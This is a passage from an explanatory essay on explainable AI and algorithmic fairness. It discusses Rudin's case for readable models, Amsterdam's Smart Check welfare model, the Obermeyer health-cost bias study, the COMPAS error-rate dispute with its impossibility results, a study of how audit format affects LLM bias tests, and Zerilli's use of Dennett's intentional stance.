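A hiring model could pass a test in the same misleading way. If an employer's managers have long rejected women unfairly, a model that also rejects them will match the records, so it will look accurate.

### Biased systems and unequal societies

Fahimi, State and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Explaining to Diagnosing*, argue that what an auditor should do after finding a suspicious factor depends on where the bias comes from. They adopt a distinction from the mathematician Paola Lopez. A bias is socio-technical if inequality has distorted the data, so that they misrepresent what they are supposed to measure. It is societal if the data accurately describe an unjust reality.

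Lopez's example is an algorithm designed for the Austrian public employment service to estimate people's chances of finding work. Only people with chances between 25% and 66% were to receive support. Being a woman, caring for relatives or lacking European citizenship lowered the estimate. If these groups do have worse chances, the estimates are accurate and the bias is societal. Lopez points out that the same figures could be used to make the inequality visible and open to political action. The system also recorded everybody as male or female, although Austrian law recognises other genders, and she classes this bias as socio-technical.

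Fahimi and colleagues apply the distinction to two invented letters, each giving the three inputs with the highest SHAP values. In one, a tech company tells a rejected job applicant that she has less than three years' experience in the sector, went to an all-female college and cannot program in Java. The college obviously indicates her gender. Fahimi and colleagues trace the bias to training data with too few women's CVs, which the company can correct, for example by adding artificial ones. The applicant can also use the letter in court. Under EU law, evidence that suggests discrimination can oblige the employer to prove there was none.

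In the other letter, a bank refuses a loan because the customer opened her oldest account ten years ago, has four credit cards and has no real estate loan. Men have historically owned more property than women, so the lack of a real estate loan is a proxy for gender, but only a reader who knows this history will notice. Since property loans also indicate financial reliability, Fahimi and colleagues class this bias as societal. Retraining the model would not remove it. They propose changing who owns property, which they connect with the philosopher Nancy Fraser's idea of justice as redistribution.

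They admit that the line is hard to draw. One could equally say that the hiring model accurately reflects a labour market that shuts women out. They also accept that a societal bias can be a good reason not to use a system at all.

The bank's use of property loans could still be unlawful indirect discrimination if the bank cannot justify it, although Fahimi and colleagues say it does not break the law. Justifying it would be difficult if other inputs predicted repayment just as well. An auditor also cannot tell from an explanation which kind of bias is present. Suppose the lender with two inputs penalises district D because its records show more defaults there. Residents may really default more often because employers have long refused to hire them, or the lender may have recorded late payments more strictly in D. The formula and the SHAP value of −1.65 are the same in both cases, so the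 auditor would have to investigate how the lender collected its records to tell them apart.

### Seven claims about explanation and fairness

People hope explanations will do much more than find suspicious inputs. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 175 articles published since 2016, grouped their statements about explanations and fairness into seven claims, and found a serious caveat to each.

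| What explanations supposedly do | Caveat |
|---|---|
| Help to make AI fair in general | Ideas of fairness conflict, and people can understand a system perfectly and still find it unfair. |
| Let people report whether a model meets a formal standard of fairness | A model that ignores a protected attribute can still produce unequal results, and companies can manipulate explanations. |
| Let people trace the sources of unfairness | The answer depends on the definition of fairness that the analyst has assumed. |
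| Help people to reduce unfairness | Removing the influence of a protected attribute can make the results less fair. |
| Help people to judge whether a system is fair | Companies can choose explanations that hide problems, and an auditor who cares only about results may not need explanations. |
| Make people see a system as fairer | Misleading explanations can do this too, and people judge largely by whether the decision went their way. |
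| Let people apply their own sense of fairness to a system | Common methods do not give them the information they need, so they may end up approving whatever the system recommends. |

Finding a protected attribute inside a model does not show whether deleting it would be fair. Suppose an auditor finds race in a university's admissions model. If richer applicants can pay for coaching and retake the entrance test, and race and wealth are connected, the same score may predict different results at university for different groups. A model that includes race can allow for this difference. Deleting race would make the model apply the majority's pattern to everybody. The law may still forbid the use of race.

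Deck and colleagues say that many of the articles are vague, do not explain why using a protected attribute is unfair, or promise more than the methods can deliver. They still consider explanation one useful tool among many. They ask researchers to specify which method they mean, which kind of fairness it serves, how it does so and who benefits.

*Mapping the Potential of Explainable AI for Fairness Along the AI Lifecycle* (Deck, Schomäcker and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper by some of the same authors, proposes counting information about the training data and the social setting as explanation too. This seems right for discrimination. A note that most of the training CVs came from men would have warned the tech company before it rejected anybody.

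### The case against explaining opaque models

Rudin thinks it is a mistake to explain opaque models when the stakes are high. Her main argument is about fidelity, which is how closely an explanation matches the model it explains. She uses "post-hoc explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that imitates the original. If it matched the original perfectly, one could use it instead of the original, so it must be wrong in some cases. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong about one person in ten, and people who read it can't tell whether it is wrong about them.

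This objection is strongest against methods such as LIME, which build a second model. But anyone with access to the original model can check a counterfactual by changing the input data and running the model again. The counterfactual can be exactly true and still mislead by what it leaves out, like the hypothetical lender's letter that mentions only income.

Even an imitation with the same outputs as the original can misrepresent how the original works. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal record, but not race. Since both inputs are correlated with race, an imitation could use race to predict similar results. Its explanation for a prediction would then be that the defendant is black, although the original never used race as an input. Rudin accuses the news organisation ProPublica of this mistake. In 2016 its journalists fitted a simple formula to scores from COMPAS, a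 commercial product for predicting rearrest. The formula included race, and they concluded that the scores depended on race even when age and record were the same. Rudin argues that COMPAS seems to use age and record in a more complicated way than the formula allowed, and may not use race at all.

If she is right, post-hoc methods can report a bias that does not exist as well as miss one that does. A black defendant might not care which inputs gave him a high score, but they could determine whether the discrimination is legally direct or indirect.

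Rudin also objects that explanations leave out too much. One common method maps the parts of an image that a neural network relied on. For a photo of a Siberian husky, the map of the evidence for "husky" looks almost the same as the map of the evidence for "transverse flute". Both maps show which parts of the image the network used, but not how it used them. In the wolf experiment, knowing which parts the model used was enough to reveal the problem.

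Readable models also have practical advantages. COMPAS ignores how serious the current charge is. Judges are supposed to account for this themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know COMPAS leaves it out. With a readable model, they would see the omission. A short model also leaves less room for clerical error. If clerks mistype 1% of the 130-odd factors in COMPAS, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.73), and two identical defendants could get different scores.

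### Whether readable models predict worse

Rudin calls it a myth that one must generally choose between accuracy and readability, which is the usual defence of opaque models. Her claim mainly concerns tables whose columns have a clear meaning, such as income or number of prior arrests. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Interpretable results helped much more, because they let the team find and correct errors in the data. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition that required entrants to build an opaque model and then explain it. Readable models did just as well, and one that Rudin had helped to build won a prize.

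She also has a theoretical reason to expect this. A limited dataset usually allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy, which she calls the Rashomon set. The larger and more varied this set is, the more likely it is to include a model that people can read. This is a good reason to look for a readable model, but it does not guarantee that one exists.

Rudin therefore suggests that the law could forbid opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. She expects resistance, since a company can hardly charge for each use of a three-line rule that anyone can copy. Building a good readable model also takes expert time and difficult computation.

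Rudin's evidence is from 2018 or earlier, and it is strongest for tabular data. *Why Should I Trust You?* notes that a formula with five or ten inputs is unsuitable for text. Rudin reports that some readable image classifiers perform nearly as well as ordinary neural networks, but an employer who uses a language model to read CVs cannot replace it with a short list of rules. Researchers have to use other tools to study the internals of such models.

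### Asthma and pneumonia

In the 1990s, researchers compared several ways of predicting which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. Another system was less accurate but readable, so researchers could see the strange rule it had learned, that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

The pattern was real. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Koch and colleagues, 2015) explains that patients with both asthma and pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that fewer of them died. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that made these patients low-risk. The researchers worried that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, along with others nobody had noticed, so they chose a simpler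 model for real patients.

Caruana and colleagues later applied a more powerful kind of readable model to the same problem, a generalized additive model. It works out a separate contribution for each input and adds them up:

*score = f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(blood pressure) + …*

Each *f* can be a curve of any shape, which a doctor can inspect on a graph. Some versions also include terms for pairs of inputs. The invented lender's formula is a very simple case, with a straight line for income and a step of −3 for the district. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that the new model was as accurate as the best of the old neural networks, and that the asthma pattern was easy to see in it. A doctor who spots such a pattern can correct that term without changing the others.

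The asthma case is probably the best argument for looking inside models. Checking the predictions against the hospital's records would only have confirmed the pattern, since asthma patients in the records really did die less often. But someone had to know enough medicine to find the pattern odd. Asthma was also a named input to the model, which a protected attribute often is not.

### Amsterdam's readable fraud model

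Amsterdam tested a model of this kind on welfare applications. Caseworkers there check each application and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit people's homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began developing a model called Smart Check to choose which applications to investigate. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors and avoid bias.

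Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the city's model, an explainable boosting machine, which is a modern type of generalized additive model. It calculated a risk score from 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, the number of addresses on file and any previous benefits, and flagged every application that scored above 0.56. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. In *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, the city promised that the algorithm would show which data had led to a flag, information that officials in the childcare benefits scandal did not have.

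The training data were 3,400 past investigations, so the model could pick up any prejudice among the people who had carried them out. The city knew this and tested for it. It ran the model on applications from 2021 and 2022 and had experts check the flagged ones, without consequences for the applicants. The results for Dutch citizens and others differed considerably:

| Results of the original model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
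|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city judged fairness by the share of all applicants in a group whom the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By this measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women. But flags on Dutch citizens were wrong more often than flags on other applicants, so judging by the share of flags that were wrong would have shown bias against Dutch citizens. If groups differ in the share of applications that need investigating,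 a model that wrongly flags anyone cannot equalise all four measures.

The city also checked its caseworkers, which few organisations do. They had the opposite bias and wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often.

To correct the model, the city's data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications that had needed investigation, they gave more weight to those from Western nationals and less to those from non-Western nationals. They did the reverse for applications without problems. After retraining, the gap between the two groups almost disappeared. But the city had corrected only for nationality, and Lighthouse Reports found that the gap between full-time parents and other applicants had grown.

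In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 new applications, this time with real consequences. It flagged more people than the caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that needed investigation. The bias had also changed direction, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch citizens more likely than other applicants. With so few applications, some of this change may be due to chance.

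In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said that he would have found it hard to justify a pilot that had shown such bias. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, would have liked another year of testing, but admitted that the city could not say for certain that the model did not discriminate. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. The Algorithm Register lists Smart Check as out of use, but its entry, last changed in September 2025, still includes the claim that the model treats groups more equally than the old process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

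Smart Check shows that a readable model can still discriminate. Its readability did have benefits, since journalists who were given several versions of the model by the city could make up an applicant and see how it would score her. But gender was not among the 15 inputs, and the city found the bias against women by counting wrong flags separately for women and men. Access to the model and its code also did not reveal why the bias had changed direction. Lighthouse Reports could explain why the model flagged too many applicants, since more than half of the training cases had needed investigation and the threshold was therefore too low for ordinary applicants, but it found the reversal harder to explain.

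None of this refutes Rudin, who claims only that bias is easier to detect and debate in a readable model, not that such a model will be fair. But it is a reason not to rely on readability as a safeguard. A court deciding whether the model indirectly discriminated against women would ask whether the city had a good reason to use it. The city would have found that hard to show, because the model was no better than the caseworkers at finding errors.

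The city went back to relying on its caseworkers, even though its own analysis had found them biased against women and Dutch citizens. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

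## The view that results should be tested and explanations are not needed

Amsterdam's data scientists could read every part of Smart Check, but they found its bias by counting the people it wrongly flagged. Advocates of outcome tests think such counts are what matter, because discrimination shows in whom a system refuses and whom it misjudges, and anyone who has the results can measure both. If a lender's software wrongly refuses twice as many black applicants as white ones, a plausible explanation of how it works does not reduce the problem. Taylor also recommended judging automated systems by their outcomes, after finding serious difficulties with a right to explanation.

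Testers can count such errors in each group, or submit matched applications that differ only in a name or some other sign of race or sex and see whether the decision changes. Secrecy and complexity hinder testers much less than they hinder people who want an explanation.

### Which decisions need an explanation

Microsoft, Google and the World Economic Forum have all endorsed some version of the principle that AI must be explainable. In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, the philosopher Scott Robbins (2019) argues that the requirement should apply to particular decisions, not to the AI that makes them. He expects his daughter to explain herself if she hits her brother, but he doesn't mind if she suddenly starts dancing and can't say why. It would be odd to conclude that children in general must be explainable. A particular decision needs an explanation because of the harm it can do,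 whether a person or a machine made it.

Robbins thinks accuracy is enough where a decision needs no explanation. One of his examples is software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It was right 93% of the time, compared with 73% for human operators, and was 30 seconds faster on average. If we refused to use it until it could give reasons, people would die. Another example is software that looks at photos of moles and flags those that may be cancerous. Dermatologists often cannot put into words what a malignant mole looks like, and nobody requires them to.

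The mole software works less well on dark skin, though it does not count skin colour against anyone. Robbins sees this as a real harm that has nothing to do with explanation. A list of the features the software relied on would not show the difference in performance, but testing it separately on patients with different skin colours would.

He does not extend this tolerance to loans or prison sentences. He thinks these decisions need explanations, so nobody should use opaque machine learning to make them. Explaining the model afterwards would not help, because of what he calls a catch-22. To check an explanation, a person must already know which considerations are acceptable. But someone who knows that could write them into an ordinary program and would not need machine learning.

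The catch is weaker than it looks, because recognising a bad consideration is much easier than listing all the good ones with the right weights. The doctors who noticed that asthma lowered a patient's predicted risk of dying could see that something was wrong, but could not have written an accurate pneumonia model by hand. Similarly, a bank may know that debt is relevant and race is not, but still need data to find out how much debt is too much.

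In *When is Explainable AI Useful?* (2025), Robbins goes further and argues that there is never an ethical need for the explanations that current methods can provide. He means post-hoc explanations of single outputs, such as those from LIME and SHAP. He distinguishes outputs that people can verify from those they can't. If software classifies a mole as cancerous, a biopsy will show whether it is, and the patient gains nothing by learning that the software reacted to the mole's edge. But when software picks the best candidate for a job, no test can show that it was right, because even if the person hired does well, a rejected candidate might have done better.

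Robbins accepts that in such cases people need to know which considerations counted, but he denies that post-hoc methods can reveal this. A complex model finds patterns that have no name in any human language, and an explanation translates these into familiar terms. Someone who does not know the original language cannot tell a good translation from a bad one. A model may also use a combination of inputs that stands in for race without anyone recognising it. Robbins compares post-hoc explanation to asking a second hiring committee to guess, from the applications and the result, what the first committee was thinking. He advises avoiding opaque models where people need to understand the decision, a position close to Rudin's.

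The point about translation seems too strong. Researchers can test an explanation method on a model whose behavior they already know. In one such test, they trained a classifier to rely on snow, and LIME marked the snow. This is some evidence that LIME will be right about other models, though it isn't proof.

Verification is also more one-sided than the biopsy example suggests. A doctor orders a biopsy when the software reports cancer, but if the software overlooks a melanoma on dark skin, no biopsy follows and nobody learns of the mistake until much later. Lenders have the reverse problem, since they find out which borrowers default but never whether the people they refused would have repaid. This matters for outcome tests as well as for explanations, because testers can count errors only where somebody eventually learns the truth. For an output like "best candidate", they can do little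 more than compare how often each group succeeds.

### A health score that passed the wrong test

The best argument for testing results comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers there run programmes for patients with complex needs, who get dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so commercial software picks out the patients likely to need the most care. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year.

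Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), used data from a large teaching hospital to examine one of the most widely used tools. They had the scores of 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically put forward anyone in the top 3% for the programme and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile. The researchers compared each score with the patient's health in the year it was meant to predict, using diagnoses, blood tests and blood pressure readings.

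At the same score, black patients were sicker than white patients. Those at the threshold for automatic selection had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, against 3.8 for white patients. They also had worse diabetes, higher blood pressure and more kidney trouble. To measure the effect on selection, the researchers simulated replacing a white patient just above the threshold with a sicker black patient just below it, and repeated this until the patients on either side were equally ill. In the simulation, the share of black patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

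The software used a year of a patient's insurance claims, but not race, to predict the cost of the patient's care in the following year. Its cost predictions were fair to black and white patients, since at the median score black patients' care went on to cost $5,147 and white patients' care $4,995. But American health care spends less on black patients than on equally ill white patients, by $1,801 a year for people with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including transport, jobs that leave no time for appointments, distrust of doctors and doctors' own prejudice. Software that predicts spending accurately will therefore rate a black patient as healthier than she is.

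A list of influential inputs would not have revealed this. Suppose a black patient with diabetes and kidney disease had asked why her score was so low. An accurate SHAP explanation might have said that she had seen few specialists and had low medical bills. Both facts would have been true, and both do predict low costs. The explanation would not have mentioned race. It also would not have mentioned the decision to predict costs instead of illness, because SHAP measures how inputs affect a prediction, not whether the model is predicting the right thing. A readable model that also predicted costs would have had the same problem.

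An outcome test would have missed the bias too if the testers had used the industry's measure, which was how well a tool predicted costs. The Society of Actuaries had assessed ten leading tools that way, including this one. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias because they measured health, and they could do that only because they had hospital records that outside testers seldom see.

Supporters of explanation could fairly claim part of the credit. "This score predicts your medical bills" explains the system as a whole, which is the kind of explanation Lazar thinks the public is owed, and it would have worried anybody who knew how unequal health spending is. But neither fact was a secret in 2019. Researchers had known about the spending gap for at least two decades, but had not yet measured its effect on the scores.

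The doctors who made the final choice did little to correct the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme, compared with the 18.3% expected if doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

The software was fairly easy to correct. The researchers trained new models on the same kind of data to predict different things. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-scoring patients in the model that predicted costs and 26.7% in the one that predicted flare-ups of chronic conditions. The manufacturer then repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed it. At equal scores, the black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than the white patients. When the manufacturer and the researchers tried predicting a combination of health and cost instead, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

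### Two ways to count COMPAS's mistakes

Everyone involved in the health study eventually agreed that something was wrong, but in the dispute over COMPAS, two sides tested the same results and reached opposite conclusions.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, from May 2016, relied on Florida's open-records law. The journalists obtained the scores of everyone whom Broward County had assessed in 2013 and 2014, and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the journalists treated anything above 4, the top of the "low" band, as a prediction that the defendant would be arrested again. For 7,214 people they had two years of follow-up. These are the results for black and white defendants:

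| Broward County defendants | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Rated above low risk | 59% | 35% |
| Rated above low risk, among those not arrested again | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those arrested again | 28% | 48% |
| Arrested again, among those rated above low risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica drew attention to the third and fourth rows. Among defendants who were not arrested again, black defendants were almost twice as likely as white ones to have been scored as higher risk. Among those who were arrested again, white defendants were more likely to have been scored as low risk. Rudin disputes ProPublica's separate claim that the scores depend on race itself. Even if she is right, the two rows still hold, because they only record which defendants COMPAS got wrong, not how it calculated their scores.

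Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, pointed to the last row. A judge wants a high score to mean the same for every defendant, and it roughly did. About six in ten defendants with high scores were arrested again, whatever their race. In its reply, ProPublica accepted that COMPAS might look fair to its customers, mainly judges, but said it looked very different to defendants it had wrongly classified as future criminals.

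Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that no adjustment to COMPAS could have satisfied both sides. Four quantities are involved. The base rate, *p*, is the share of a group who are in fact arrested again. The positive predictive value, *PPV*, is the share of high-risk ratings that turn out to be correct, which was Northpointe's standard. The false-negative rate, *FNR*, is the share of those arrested again whom the score missed. The false-positive rate, *FPR*, is the share of those not arrested again whom it wrongly rated high. They are tied together by arithmetic:

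$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-PPV}{PPV} \cdot (1-FNR)$$

In a hypothetical example with two groups of 1,000 people, 60% of high-risk ratings are correct in each group, and 40% of the people who will be arrested again are not rated high-risk. The first group has a base rate of 50%, so 500 people will be arrested again, and 300 of them are rated high-risk. Those 300 are 60% of all high-risk ratings, so there are 500 such ratings and 200 are wrong. The 200 wrong ratings are among the 500 people who will not be arrested again, so the false-positive rate is 40%.

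In the second group the base rate is 30%, so 300 people will be arrested and 700 will not. The score rates 300 people high, including 180 of those who will be arrested. The other 120 are false positives, so the false-positive rate is only 17%. The score treats the two groups identically by Northpointe's standard, but a member of the first group who will not be arrested is still more than twice as likely to be rated high.

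The first group's false-positive rate could be lowered to 17%, but only by creating another difference between the groups. If 60% of high-risk ratings must still be correct, the score would miss 74% of the people in the first group who will be arrested, compared with 40% in the second. If it must still catch as large a share of them as before, about 78% of its high-risk ratings would be correct in the first group and 60% in the second, so the same rating would imply a different chance of arrest in each group.

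Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general result for scores that express a probability. They set three conditions: a 70% risk score should mean a 70% chance of arrest in each group, people who will not be arrested should have the same average score in both groups, and so should people who will be arrested. A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates, and it can come close to meeting all three only if one of these is close to true. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so a court can't avoid the conflict by returning to human judgement.

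These proofs show that a tester has to choose a standard and defend the choice, not that outcome tests are useless. Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept and that much depends on what a court does with the score. Suppose a court gives 12 months to everyone rated above low risk and three months to everyone else. With ProPublica's error rates, among defendants who would not have been arrested again, black defendants would serve almost two months longer on average than white defendants (9 × 0.214 ≈ 1.9). Some US probation services instead use risk scores to decide who gets help. There, a false alarm brings extra support, and the people with a grievance are those wrongly rated low risk.

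Obermeyer and colleagues knew about the conflict and chose their measure based on the health score's purpose. The score was supposed to direct help to the sickest, so they checked whether people with the same score were equally sick. Courts have a harder choice because they want a risk score both to protect the public and to treat people who will do no harm fairly, and these aims favour different measures.

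*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in how the journalists had assembled the data that both sides relied on. The mistake inflated the overall rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%, and so also distorted the share of high-risk ratings that were correct. It barely changed the false-positive and false-negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still held.

A deeper problem is that the records show arrests, which are an imperfect guide to crime. As Obermeyer and colleagues point out, police watch some groups more closely than others. If officers are quicker to arrest black people for the same behaviour, some of the difference in base rates comes from policing, and some of the "correct" high-risk ratings only predict where officers will look. Arrests would then be a flawed measure of crime, as medical bills were of illness. The health researchers could use blood tests to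 measure illness more directly, but nobody has an equivalent for crimes that the police never recorded.

### When the test affects the result

Matched applications avoid some of these difficulties, because a tester who changes only the name does not need to know who deserved the job. But the result can depend on how the tester words the question.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, checked an earlier finding that the format of a test can change its result. In a study of charitable aid, language models had favoured minority claimants when rating requests one at a time, but had penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side. This would let a company pick the format that made its model look best. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 prompts to five current models, mostly about job applications, credit files and emergency patients that were identical except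 for the name. The prompts asked for a rating from 1 to 5, a yes or no, or a ranking of four candidates.

The reversal did not appear. They had planned 36 comparisons between groups, and none showed a difference that survived correction for the number of comparisons. Several features of the test did affect what it could find, however:

- When the four candidates had identical files and names that suggested different races, the models ranked them all equal. They did the same when only a hobby differed, so the ties may reflect nothing more than identical files, and this version of the test reveals no preference either way.
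- Asked in their own words what such a request was for, the models called it a test of fairness 89% of the time. When the researchers disguised the test by giving the candidates files of different quality, the figure was 2%.
- In the disguised rankings, being listed first was worth 0.094 standard deviations. The largest effect of race or gender was 0.049.
- In one extra test with reworded instructions, applicants with black names averaged 3.01 out of 5 and those with white names 3.43. The cause was a scheduling error that had paired black names with weaker applications. After the researchers dealt the applications out evenly, the averages were 3.23 and 3.17.

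The last of these is the most instructive, because it happened to people who were looking for that kind of error. Someone who stopped at the first result could have published what looked like strong evidence of racism when there was none.

The study's title claims a little more than its figures support. As Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge, the effect of list position is uncertain enough that it may be no bigger than the largest demographic effect. The results also do not show that the models are unbiased. To test their method, the researchers planted artificial biases in the data. The method recovered a large bias almost exactly, but could not distinguish one of 0.1 standard deviations from zero. Names are also a weaker signal of race than, say, a dialect or a photograph.

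### Testers need to know who belongs to which group

To compare groups, somebody has to record who is in them. Obermeyer and colleagues could use the race that patients had reported to the hospital. ProPublica used the racial categories recorded by the Broward County sheriff's office. The invented lender has never asked its applicants about race, so neither it nor a regulator with all its files can tell how many black applicants it refuses. The lender could guess applicants' race from their names and addresses, but some guesses would be wrong, which would make the comparison less accurate.

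Removing a protected attribute from a model does little to prevent discrimination, and if institutions also delete it from their files, discrimination becomes hard to detect. But people have good reasons not to want such records kept, as the Dutch tax authorities' use of nationality data showed. One solution is to have a separate body hold the data and run the tests, so that the people making the decisions never see the data.

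Testers have to simplify even when they have good records. The health study counted anyone who identified as black as black, whatever else they had reported, so it could not examine people with more than one racial identity. Dividing people into finer groups also makes each group smaller, and Amsterdam's pilot was already too small to rule out chance.

Testing results also takes time. ProPublica could count COMPAS's errors only after two years, and by then judges had used the scores on thousands of people. Testing a model on old cases before anyone uses it helps, but Smart Check passed such a test for bias by nationality and then showed bias in a different direction on new applications.

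### Why a disparity exists and whether it is justified

Suppose a tester has solved all these problems and finds that the lender refuses 60% of minority applicants and 30% of everyone else. The district rule would produce a gap like this. So would an income requirement applied equally to everybody, if minority applicants earned less, or careless staff who often mistyped the incomes on forms from one branch. The percentages are the same in each case, but the lender should reconsider its rule in the first, ask whether it needs such a high income requirement in the second, and check its forms in the third.

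More data of the same kind may not help to detect discrimination. Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus make this point in a 2020 *Nature* article, reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. In their example, officials decide on work visas, and the records show each applicant's country, religion, type of work and result. Records from a country where religion affects the decision can look exactly like records from one where it does not, because religion is also correlated with country of origin. Telling them apart requires experiments or knowledge from outside the records. Matched applications are one such experiment, but Kusner and Loftus warn that few things about a person are as easy to change as a name, so these experiments can underestimate discrimination.

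Obermeyer and colleagues say much the same about their own field. Outsiders can often document a disparity, but without access to the software they can only guess at its cause. The researchers found the bias by comparing scores with illness. They traced it to the prediction of costs because, unusually, they could also see the software's inputs and what it was trained to predict.

Knowing the cause does not settle whether the practice is justified, which is the question that decides most cases of indirect discrimination. There was some reason to predict costs, since the programmes were partly meant to save money and it seemed reasonable that the most expensive patients would benefit most. But Obermeyer and colleagues cite evidence that the programmes mainly prevent medical emergencies and do not lower costs overall. In their experiments, changing the target from costs to illness reduced the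 share of all costs accounted for by the top 3% of patients from 16.5% to 12.1%. A hospital that wanted to keep the old score would have to argue that identifying patients who account for more of the costs was worth passing over so many sick black patients.

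## Whether a system without intentions can give reasons

A hospital can give its reasons for using a score that passes over sick black patients, but the software that calculates the score may have no reasons at all, as Taylor objected in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*. If Taylor is right, a SHAP value or a counterfactual shows a refused applicant what caused the refusal, but the applicant would be wrong to treat that cause as somebody's reason for refusing them.

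John Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions* (2022), argues that a system's lack of intentions matters less than it seems. Building on the work of another philosopher, Daniel Dennett, he thinks people can usefully treat many automated systems as if they had beliefs and goals, and that an explanation in those terms is often enough to judge a decision.

### Dennett's three stances

Dennett distinguished three "stances", or strategies for predicting what something will do. Someone who takes the physical stance uses the laws of physics, and could in principle predict a chess computer's next move by calculating how electrons flow through its chips. Someone who takes the design stance ignores the physics and uses how the thing is meant to function, for example by reading the program's code. A diagram of a chainsaw's parts is more useful for predicting what the chainsaw will do than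 a physics textbook.

Someone who takes the intentional stance treats a chess computer as a rational agent that knows the rules, knows where the pieces are, and wants to win. An opponent can list the 20 or 30 legal moves, rank them from best to worst, and expect the computer to choose one of the top few. The prediction will sometimes be wrong, but it takes far less work than going through millions of lines of code.

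Dennett attributes beliefs and desires to anything whose behaviour is much easier to predict when treated as an agent's, even if nothing inside it resembles a human belief. An alarm clock does not qualify, because it is simple enough for people to predict from its design. Zerilli adopts this undemanding notion. He takes a machine's "beliefs" to be whatever plays the same role in explaining its behaviour as beliefs play in explaining ours.

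### Machines in the place of officials

Software that decides on parole or benefits does a job that an official used to do. Zerilli argues that the same standards should apply to both, unless something special about the software calls for different ones. People judge officials by their beliefs and goals. A judge may explain a lenient sentence by saying that she believed the offender was remorseful and that she wanted to rehabilitate him. Nobody asks for a scan of her brain, which would be at least as hard to read as a neural network.

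The scan would also be less useful. Zerilli imagines a council that bans tall buildings. It could publish images of each member's brain at crucial moments before the vote, or it could say that it wants to preserve the area's recreational facilities and believes the ban is necessary to do so. A developer can dispute the second explanation.

Zerilli asks for explanations with an intentional structure because they are short and people understand them. They must also predict the system's behaviour. If a parole officer says he refused a prisoner because of a violent offence, we expect him to refuse the next prisoner with a similar record. If he doesn't, the stated reason was probably not the real one. But an explanation must do more than predict, since an exact copy of a neural network would predict the network's behaviour perfectly and leave everyone as puzzled as before. Zerilli proposes that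 a machine's explanations should predict its decisions at least as well as officials' explanations predict theirs, although he admits that nobody may be able to measure how well officials' explanations do this.

An explanation that meets both conditions gives people who know the field, such as lawyers who know the sentencing rules, enough to work out whether the decision was good, but it does not make the decision good.

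The argument extends an earlier one by Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019). Their paper, *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, reviewed evidence that human decisions are often opaque too, and warned against holding machines to a standard that people do not meet. They thought that some proposed regulations demand too much because their supporters overestimate how well we understand one another. A team of psychologists, quoted in *The Psychologist*, has since argued similarly that it may harm society to demand more transparency from accurate algorithms than from less accurate people whom "we delude ourselves to understand". The magazine adds that much depends on whether the algorithm really is more accurate.

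### A parole network

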